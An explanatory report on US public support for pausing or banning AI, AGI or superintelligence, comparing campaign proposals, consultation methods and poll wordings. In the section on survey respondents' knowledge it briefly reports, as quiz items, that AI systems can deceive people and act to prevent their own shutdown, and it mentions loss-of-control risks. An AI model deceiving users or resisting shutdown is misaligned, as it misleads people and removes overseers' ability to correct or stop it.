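# Public support for halting AI or only artificial general intelligence: evidence from polls and citizen deliberation

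## The proposals to halt AI and the ways of asking the public about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or spotting a tumour on a scan. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and a few politicians have called for a halt to some part of it. A halt can be of any length and includes both a pause, which has a planned end (a date or a condition such as proof of safety), and a ban, which has none. The best-known campaigns usually target the most capable models, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across nearly all of them). Hardly any of these campaigns seek to stop all AI.

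Governments, pollsters and researchers have asked the public about such halts, but the answers are hard to compare because both the proposals and the ways of asking differ. A person can want a permanent ban on superintelligence and no ban on today's chatbots without contradiction, and may answer differently after four days of discussion than after ten seconds with a survey question.

### What a halt would stop

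Anyone proposing a halt has to decide which AI it covers, which activities it stops, how long it lasts, and what must happen before work can restart. The halt could cover all AI, or only the most capable models, AGI or superintelligence. It could stop companies from developing or releasing models, or stop people from using them. Companies develop a model mostly by training it, a long and expensive computation in which the model learns from data.

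The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first such demand to reach a wide public. The non-profit's open letter, published the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". It drew more than 31,000 signatures. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or products already on the market, and that "more powerful" could be measured by the total computation used for a model.

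It is unclear whether the pause in the letter would end after six months. Signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. *Policymaking in the Pause*, which the institute published a few weeks later, described the same demand as a pause lasting until such protocols exist and ensure that systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which could take years. A pollster who asks about a six-month pause is therefore measuring support for the mildest reading of the letter.

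Specialists have also used "pause" to mean different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* is a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, many of whom had signed the letter. The organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Some debaters wanted to stop only just before AI became dangerous, some wanted to stop until a regulator was operating, and others wanted a total stop, for decades if possible. David Manheim, one of the debaters, wrote afterwards that the biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were", since many opponents were attacking something the supporters had never suggested. Survey respondents are unlikely to guess which kind of pause a pollster means.

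PauseAI (2024), a volunteer movement, proposes a pause with no fixed term. It wants nobody to train general systems that outdo GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and there is democratic control over them. The pause would apply to any model that has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Companies could deploy a model only once it showed no dangerous capabilities. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI says it does not want to ban all AI, "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". Image recognition for diagnosing cancer, for example, could continue.

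PauseAI (2025) describes the pause it demands as "temporary". But under both versions of the proposal, PauseAI would never allow such systems to be trained if no one worked out how to make them safe. Nobody can therefore know in advance whether the pause will turn out to be a ban.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" has also become dated. No product on the market was more powerful than GPT-4 in March 2023, but by late 2026 ordinary chatbots are. A demand that originally left every existing product alone would now forbid companies to train replacements for most of the leading ones, and respondents today may well not know whether the chatbot they use is more powerful than GPT-4.

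Stop AI, a protest group that barricades the entrances of AI companies, wants governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI", which it equates with AGI. It argues that no experiment could ever show that AGI will stay safe forever, so it offers no condition for restarting development. When asked whether it wants to ban all AI, it answers, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

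Stop AI's demands come close to a halt on all AI, although its slogan suggests a ban only on AGI. The group wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, and then to phase out any neural network (the technique behind nearly all current AI) whose training took more than 10<sup>12</sup> operations. A laptop can perform that many in seconds, so the limit would rule out almost every neural network in use today. The group also wants a complete ban on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Its stated target has varied. In January 2026 its social media profile named superintelligence as the thing to ban, while UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), published a month later, still listed AGI among the group's targets.

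Of these proposals, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), another Future of Life Institute initiative, has the widest coalition of supporters and the narrowest target. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press reported this as a ban, as in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). But in the institute's press release, now on its site as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense",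 only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The proposal is a pause because the prohibition would lift once its two conditions were met, but it has no end date and could last a very long time.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that includes both kinds of halt. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. Its definition of superintelligence is unusually wide, covering systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what others call AGI. On the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that the company's new model, Astra, could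 be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, a ban on deploying AGI would mean taking a product off the market.

| Proposal | Object | Activity | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Training | At least six months | None in the headline demand; safety protocols in the later brief |
| PauseAI, 2024 and 2025 | The largest general-purpose models | Training; release of models with dangerous capabilities | Open | Known to be safe, and under democratic control |
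| Stop AI | AGI by name; in the detailed demands, most neural networks | Development and much use | Permanent | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Superintelligence | Development | Open | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Sanders and Casar, the ban | Superintelligence, defined so as to include AGI | Development and deployment | Permanent | None |
| Sanders and Casar, the pause | "Advanced AI" | Development | Until a regulator is running | Rules and a model review process |

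Some demands don't fit the grid well. Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 wanted the head of every major laboratory to promise a pause on frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly does the same, which is a condition for *starting* a pause. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined them, praises the precision of that demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) and adds that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. Another 2026 bill, from Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, would ban new or upgraded AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law.

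None of the proposals in the table states "all AI" as its target. A poll question about stopping all AI therefore tests an idea with few organised advocates, and the level of support for it is weak evidence of support for what the campaigns want.

### How to ask the public

The one-sentence statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition but includes no method for checking whether it has been met. Five methods are in common use, and they differ mainly in how much participants learn and discuss before they answer.

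In an **opinion poll**, a pollster questions a sample of people picked to resemble the population, either at random or by filling quotas for traits such as age and sex. Respondents answer alone, using only what they already know and the information in the question. The results are percentages for options the pollster wrote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes these results as "instinctive opinions on constrained options". A poll's great strength is its sample, because a good one allows an estimate for the whole country, with a margin of error.

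A weakness of polling on a subject like AGI is the non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot by someone with no settled opinion. The classic test is to ask people about something that does not exist. Sturgis and Smith did this in Britain and report in *Fictitious issues revisited* that a significant minority of the public will evaluate policy issues the researchers had invented. People who declared more interest in politics were more likely to do so, and this link was stronger when the interviewer had asked about their interest first, perhaps because they then felt they ought to have a view. An explicit "don't know" option considerably reduces such answers, so it matters whether a poll on AI offers one.

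A respondent who has never heard of AGI is in much the same position as one asked about an invented law, even though AGI does exist as an idea. Respondents who know the term may disagree about what it means. The Future of Life Institute used it in 2023 for systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Stop AI uses it for a system more intelligent and economically productive than any one human in every domain. Many people will picture a robot from a film. A one-sentence question also rarely covers more than two or three of the four parts of a halt, so respondents fill in the rest themselves. A question about "all AI" is easier in one respect, since most people have used some AI and can answer from experience, though they may be thinking of chatbots and forgetting spam filters.

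People with no opinion on AGI can still give meaningful poll answers about it, because they may have firm opinions on technology companies, or on taking risks with things nobody understands, and may apply them sensibly to AGI. But such answers are likely to change easily with the wording of the question.

An **open consultation** is an online exercise in which anyone may submit proposals in their own words and vote on other people's. The main example on AI was held in 2024, ahead of the Paris AI summit. Participants get at most a short introduction to the topic, and they read one another's proposals but don't discuss them. The result is a ranked list of proposals. Because participants select themselves, a campaign with a good mailing list can supply most of them, and the votes can't be used to estimate what the population thinks. Ranking can distort the results further. *Deliberative Technology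 for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes how posts with many votes on forums such as Reddit rise, are seen by more people, and collect more votes. One advantage over a poll is that people can propose a kind of halt that nobody thought to ask about.

**Statement-voting** keeps the free text and analyses the votes more carefully. On Polis, the best-known platform, participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, many written by other participants, and can add their own. The organiser may recruit a sample or just publish a link. Again, participants do not talk to each other. The software groups people who voted alike and looks for statements with support in every group. Konya and colleagues give the formula for two groups: multiply the share who agree in one by the share who agree in the other. If the groups are equal in size, a statement with 90% support in one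 and 20% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a statement with 55% in both scores about 0.30, although overall support is 55% in each case. A high score therefore indicates common ground, and a proposal to halt AI that was popular overall but divisive would score poorly.

When people vote only on whether they agree with each statement, someone who agrees with both "stop all AI" and "stop AGI" has not revealed which she would choose. Remesh, a similar platform on which a moderator leads a session of about an hour, adds votes between pairs of statements, which can show this preference. Participants don't have time to vote on everything, so a model estimates the missing votes, and Remesh's results include these estimates. Revel and Pénigaud give the model's reported accuracy as 75 to 80%.

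A **deliberative poll** measures people's opinions before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988 to address what Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?* calls "rational ignorance": busy people have little reason to study an issue or face its trade-offs when one opinion among millions will hardly matter. Organisers first poll a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together, typically 200 or more of them. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and put their groups' questions to experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the original questions again. Some organisers also re-poll people who stayed at home, to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the week's news. According to Stanford, the change in answers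 shows what the public would conclude if it had the chance to learn more, though political theorists dispute this. The organisers still choose the questions and answer options, so if the questionnaire has no item on AGI, the results will not show what participants concluded about it, even if they discussed it all weekend.

A **citizens' assembly** takes longest and gives its members the most freedom. Organisers choose members by lot and balance the group by traits such as age, education and place of residence, so that it mirrors the population. Bürgerrat's *Quality standards for citizens' assemblies* gives 35 to 200 members as a sufficient size. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* sets a minimum of four full days, often spread over several months. Members hear from experts and from people the issue affects, and can usually ask for further witnesses. Facilitators then help them weigh the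 evidence and draft recommendations "in their own words", as the OECD puts it. Recommendations in the final report have majority support, and sometimes there is also a minority report.

An assembly's verdict is hard to compare with a poll result because members can change the proposal they vote on. When asked about stopping AI, they can narrow what would be halted, exempt medical uses, or add a condition nobody had proposed to them. Their verdict is also addressed to decision makers. Chwalisz, who counted such processes for the OECD, included only those that a public authority had set up and whose recommendations decision makers had agreed to respond to or act on.

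## National opinion polls on slowing, pausing or banning AI and superintelligence

### The pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% held this view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

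Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In February, 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and around 1 June 65% did so in a YouGov poll (2026). A few weeks before that, 71% had said so in response to a similar question, so phrasing or chance can move the figure by several points. The share has probably risen since 2023, when *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* put it at 49%, though that was a different survey.

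People with no real opinion probably don't account for much of the "too fast" response. In Pew's poll 16% said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked one of the three speeds. If many of the people who say "too fast" were guessing, the share saying so should have been noticeably lower in Pew's poll, and it wasn't. The unsure seem to have come from the other two groups. In Pew's poll 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

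Democrats and Republicans agree less than they did. In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Around the time of the September poll, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, so some Republicans may have followed the president. Differences between the two pollsters' samples and questions could also explain part of the wider gap.

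None of these answers shows support for halting AI, since people who say it is moving too fast may only want it to slow down. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was advancing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That answer is even weaker evidence, because people can be surprised by the speed of something they welcome.

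### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac asked directly about stopping AI development in the same week as AP-NORC's poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what US AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or had no opinion. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the poll of 1,202 adults, correctly reports that nearly eight in ten favour slowing or stopping AI, though most of them chose slowing.

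Subtracting the 30% who chose to stop from AP-NORC's "too fast" figure leaves about 34% of adults who think AI is developing too fast but would not stop it, roughly half of all those who say "too fast". This assumes that everyone who chose to stop also thinks AI is developing too fast; if some don't, the share is larger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

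Even the 30% chose a fairly mild halt. The option covers "powerful" systems without defining them, so some respondents may have been thinking of current chatbots and others of systems that do not exist yet. The condition for restarting is also weak. Read literally, it would let companies resume once someone had a good way of testing their systems, whatever the tests then showed. Many respondents surely took it to mean that the systems must pass, but PauseAI, for one, demands much more than an evaluation.

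The same respondents were much keener on regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. But 69% also agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear which they would prioritize. Respondents' fears also only partly match those of the campaigns. Asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents doing so. Halting AGI would mainly address the second danger, since criminals and governments can already misuse existing models.

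Support is highest when pollsters ask about caution. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In December 2025 Fox News reported that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. A person who opposes every proposal to halt AI could honestly choose the cautious answer in both polls, since a company can be careful by testing its models thoroughly and still release them on schedule.

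Support for a slowdown was lower when a pollster also gave reasons to speed AI up. In January 2024, the polling company Verasight told respondents that some people want to speed AI up because it will improve lives and make economies richer, while others want to slow it down because of safety risks. According to Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up, and 29% took neither side.

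### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The most detailed poll on superintelligence comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published in the same year as the institute's superintelligence statement, summarises a survey of 2,000 US adults. The firm Bryson Gillette recruited respondents by text message and through a panel, interviewed them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the sample to match the population. The reported margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

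Few people have a settled idea of AGI or superintelligence, so the survey gave respondents descriptions, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. "Expert-level AI", close to what others call AGI, means systems that can work towards complicated aims autonomously and match "skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". Examples include running a research project from start to finish, treating patients as well as a specialist, and learning entirely new skills. "Superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", for instance by outmanoeuvring human organisations or designing better AI.

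Both descriptions name companies that are trying to build such systems and call the matter controversial, with one clause each for supporters and critics. The wording is stronger for superhuman AI, which is described as having "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", while expert-level AI has "many benefits" and "significant risks". Respondents also read in the second description that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Any difference between the answers about the two kinds of AI may therefore come partly from the descriptions.

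Respondents also rated benefits as reasons to develop each kind of AI and risks as reasons not to. For expert-level AI, they rated the benefits more highly. 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, while 64% called the top-rated risk, systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, a good reason not to. Ratings for superhuman AI were about even, with 67% calling solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it and 66% saying the same of both human extinction and loss of control as reasons not to. Many people evidently accept both arguments. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found the same mix of views, with 66% agreeing that AI in science will let humanity push beyond its current limits and 59% agreeing that it will cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

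The main question was how, if at all, each kind of AI should be developed. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by their answers into three groups: "not bought in", "ambiguous" and "bought in". The first group contains both people who would never develop the technology and people who would wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
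| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Not until it is safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The much-quoted 64% against developing superhuman AI is the sum of the first two rows, so it combines support for a ban with support for a pause. About a third of Americans would let development go ahead if scientists agreed that superhuman AI was safe, which is roughly what the superintelligence statement proposes, while 30% would still oppose it.

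Total support for a halt, either a pause or a ban, was only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI (64% compared with 57%). Support for a ban rose much more, from 17% to 30%, while support for a pause fell. The prospect of more powerful AI seems to have made people who already wanted a halt more likely to want a permanent one.

The institute also reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but those people chose the answer that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". Another 11 or 12% were content with normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Counting both groups, opponents of a halt are still few, but about three times as many as the headline figure of 5%. Bryson Gillette's own summary contains a different error. It puts the "bought in" group for expert-level AI at just under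 one in ten, while the detailed results give 17%.

The survey also asked respondents whether they supported various approaches to "advanced AI". An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe got 64%, coincidentally the same number as before, and slow, heavily regulated development got 73%. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, even though the two are incompatible. These people may have meant that either would be better than the present course. The 64% therefore includes everyone who finds a pause acceptable, many of whom might prefer regulation if they had to choose.

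### What knowledge of AI had to do with it

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge of AI by asking whether it could already do various things, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. Most respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Overall, 24% of respondents had a high score (12 to 16 correct answers), 61% had a moderate score (8 to 11), and 15% had a low score (7 or fewer).

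| Position | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt expert-level AI (never, or not until safe) | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Develop expert-level AI | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Halt superhuman AI (never, or not until safe) | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Develop superhuman AI | 13% | 15% | 23% |

People who scored well were much more likely to want a halt, and they treated the two kinds of AI almost alike. Perhaps they thought one would soon lead to the other. 42% of high scorers appear to have rated this very likely, compared with 20% of low scorers.

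The institute concludes that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. That may be true, but the test partly measures alarm about AI. Someone who believes that AI deceives people and resists being switched off gets two more answers right and has two more reasons to want a halt. Age may also explain part of the link, since nearly half of high scorers are 55 or older and older people were more likely to want a halt.

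Self-assessed knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Of those who would halt superhuman AI, 55% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, while 36% of those who would develop it claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Either the self-declared experts overrate themselves, or the test misses what they know, or both. Either way, the figures don't show that teaching people about AI would change their minds, since nobody in the survey answered both before and after learning more about it.

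Low scorers also showed the clearest signs of non-attitudes (answers given without a settled opinion). An immediate pause was their second most popular approach to advanced AI, yet 39% supported unrestricted development, among the highest shares of any group.

### Polls by campaigners and by others

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt and ends its summary by calling the results "a clear mandate for policymakers". The AI Policy Institute, a US non-profit that often polls on AI, is also an advocate, though a milder one. In its founding announcement, it promised to "advocate for a cautious approach", with policymakers deciding which experiments are worth the risk.

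Its questions tend to stop just short of proposing a halt. In June 2024, as Time reported, 50% of voters wanted the US to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The question proposed to do this through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements", which a company might satisfy, so "prevent" did not necessarily mean a ban. An earlier survey, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, found 64% in favour of a government capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research if necessary, and 16% against. Respondents could support having that capacity without believing that a shutdown was already needed.

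There is little sign that campaigners' polls exaggerate support for a pause. In summer 2025 Verasight, a polling company rather than a campaign group, asked 1,509 US adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. Support for an immediate pause was similar in the Future of Life Institute's survey, at 64%. But Verasight began its question by saying that "some experts" had proposed the pause and gave no argument against it, which slanted the question towards support.

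Support for a halt is also weak evidence of how much people care. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A politician could reasonably expect to lose few votes by ignoring a majority that supports a halt but gives AI such low priority.

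### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table sets out what each pollster asked. All of these polls sampled Americans, so they are evidence about one country.

| Poll | Date and sample | Run or sponsored by | Wording, in whole or part | Object | Condition for restarting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026; 2,140 adults | Associated Press and NORC | AI is developing "too fast" | AI in general; no halt proposed | None | 64% agree |
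| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026; 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University | "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | Powerful AI, undefined | Safety can be evaluated | 30%; another 47% would slow down |
| Verasight | July–August 2025; 1,509 adults | Verasight | "temporary pause" on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" | Close to AGI | Stronger regulations | 67% in favour |
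| Bryson Gillette, expert-level AI | September–October 2025; 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt | Never develop, or only once safe and controllable | Close to AGI | None, or confirmed safety and control | 17% never; 40% not until safe |
| Bryson Gillette, superhuman AI | Same survey | Same sponsor | Same options | Superintelligence | None, or confirmed safety and control | 30% never; about 34% not until safe |
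| Future of Life Institute, pause | Same survey | Same sponsor | "immediate pause" | Advanced AI | Proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, in Time | June 2024; voters | AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution | Prevent any country from building a powerful AI system | Powerful AI | None stated; the means are restrictions and testing | 50%, against 23% for racing ahead |

The gap between the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and the 67% in Verasight's doesn't show that Americans are twice as willing to halt AGI as to halt powerful AI in general, because the two questions also differed in almost every other way. Quinnipiac asked about a "stop" and offered slowing down as an alternative, while Verasight asked about a "temporary pause" and let respondents only support it, oppose it or say they were unsure. The conditions for restarting were also different, and more than a year passed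 between the polls, during which AI improved a great deal.

The option of slowing down could explain the whole gap. If Quinnipiac had asked only whether respondents supported or opposed stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, the 30% who chose that option would presumably have supported it. So would some of the 47% who preferred to slow down, since many of them might rather stop than carry on as before. Total support would then be between 30% and 77%. Verasight's 67% for a pause on AGI lies within that range, so the two polls don't show whether a halt on powerful AI is more or less popular than a halt on AGI.

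The table also has no question about stopping all AI. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, but only about its speed, and the questions that mention a halt limit it to powerful, advanced or superhuman systems. To find out how much support depends on what would be stopped, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give both halves the same question and answer options, changing only the words for what would stop.

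## Answers about AI and AGI compared within one survey, and the effect of wording

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which half the sample answered questions about all AI and the other half about AGI. The nearest substitute is a survey in which the same people answered questions about both. This eliminates differences between samples and dates, but not differences in wording.

### The AIMS survey

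The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how people regard digital minds, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) since 2021. In 2023 it added a supplement on AI safety, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July, soon after GPT-4 came out. The sample roughly matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

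Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average scores below come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), and the percentages come from the institute's summary of the results.

| Statement | Agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supports public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% | 4.88 |
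| Supports government regulation that slows AI development | 71% | 4.90 |
| Opposes government regulation that slows AI development | 37% | 3.40 |
| Supports a six-month pause on AI development | 69% | not given |
| Supports banning AGI that is smarter than humans | 63% | 4.66 |
| Supports a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% | 4.64 |
| Supports a global ban on developing sentience in AI | about 70% | 4.82 |

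Support for slowing AI was eight points higher than support for banning AGI, but the two statements differ in both the action and its target. Slowing is milder than banning, which should raise support, while AI in general includes products people like, which should lower it. The institute included no statement about banning all AI or slowing AGI, so it couldn't separate these effects, and the gap doesn't show that people are keener to restrain AI in general than AGI.

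Bullock and colleagues found that people who supported slowing AI also tended to support the three bans on advanced kinds of AI. They averaged each person's answers on slowing AI and on the bans, and the correlation between the two averages was 0.64. People who thought AI dangerous were much more likely to favour both. However, after adjusting for age, income, politics and other traits, the researchers found that respondents who came across AI more often were less willing to slow it but no less willing to ban the advanced kinds. At least some people therefore seem to have judged the AI they knew separately from the AI they had only heard about.

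The third row of the table is a reason to be careful with all the others. In it, 71% said they support regulation that slows AI and 37% said they oppose it, so about 8% must have agreed with both statements. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence. The statements about bans had no reversed version, so nobody knows how much of the 63% is due to acquiescence.

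The institute's percentages may also be higher than an ordinary pollster's. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, explain that AIMS counts anyone who at least "somewhat" agrees and excludes people who chose "no opinion". If the institute calculated the AGI figure this way and, for example, 15% had no opinion, 63% would be equivalent to 54% of the whole sample.

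The figures in the table are more than three years old. In the latest published wave, from November and December 2024, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, but Pauketat and colleagues give no new figure for AGI. The institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), which gives no results.

The institute reports 58% support on the sentience question for 2021, 62% for 2023 and 66% for 2024, but these figures are weak evidence of a trend because its 2023 supplement put support at about 70%. The two 2023 results differ by about 8 points, as much as the 2021 and 2024 results do.

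### What respondents took AGI to mean

The institute deliberately left AGI undefined, relying on the public's own understanding of the term. When it asked how soon various kinds of AI would arrive, the median estimate was two years for AGI and five for both "human-level AI" and superintelligence. Specialists would find this order strange, because many of them use AGI and human-level AI to mean nearly the same thing. Many respondents probably took "general" to mean something modest, such as a chatbot that can do more kinds of task. Others may have been guessing.

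The public's early date for AGI isn't in itself evidence of ignorance, and it may turn out to be more accurate than the forecasters' date. At the end of 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who had a definition of AGI, were predicting it for 2032. But by September 2026, OpenAI's president was saying that his company's new model might qualify as AGI.

Respondents were probably reacting to the idea of AI that outsmarts people, and the term AGI made little difference. The full statement was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Support was almost identical for the statement about data centres, which also had the words "smarter than humans" but not the term AGI. If respondents had a slightly better chatbot in mind, most of them wanted to outlaw a product they expected within two years, which would be a startling result.

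The 63% is therefore better evidence about superintelligence than about AGI, which usually means AI that matches people. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, so respondents still had to decide for themselves what the AI would be smarter at.

AIMS respondents also could not say how long the ban should last. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) offered "never" and "not until it is safe" as separate answers about superhuman AI, 30% chose the first and about 34% the second. Their combined share is close to the share who agreed to a "ban" in AIMS, so perhaps half of the people who agreed to one there would have accepted a pause instead.

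The sentience question has a similar problem. In the 2024 wave, 17% of respondents believed that sentient AI already existed and 38% weren't sure, so some of them presumably thought a ban on developing it would cover products already on sale.

### Rewording a question about a six-month pause

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, YouGov told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% said yes. The question gave only the argument for a pause, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens later in April and randomly assigned them one of three wordings.

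Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults its own version of YouGov's question the same month. It kept the wording similar but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added a short opposing view from other technology leaders.

| Poll, all April 2023 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | For the pause | 69% | 13% |
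| YouGov, second poll | For the pause, in the same words | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | For and against | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | For and against, without the number of signatories | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but its test was too small to establish that. Each wording went to about 330 people, so a difference of less than seven or eight points could easily be due to chance.

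The largest change within YouGov's own results, a fall in support from 69% to 61%, occurred between two polls that asked the original question in the same words. YouGov ran the first poll soon after the letter, when the signatories were in the news. In the second, it asked about human extinction before the pause instead of afterwards. Thinking about extinction first should have raised support for a pause, if anything, so the fading news is the more likely cause of the fall.

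Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure, but YouGov had also given both sides to one of its groups, and 60% of them still supported the pause. The difference may come from who answered. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population by age, education, party and other traits. In 2024 the Sentience Institute ran AIMS on Prolific as well as on its usual panels, and support for banning sentient AI was 57% on Prolific and 66% on the panels. Pauketat and colleagues found that demographic differences explained little of the gap between the two samples' attitudes, so adjusting for demographics may not remove it. The gap is nine points in both cases, but the AIMS comparison concerned a different question in a different year.

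Rethink Priorities also warned that questions like these might elicit "pseudo-opinions" (non-attitudes), because the subject is complicated and was new to most respondents. Its other results give some support for this concern. A majority supported a pause, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 31% who expected the reverse.

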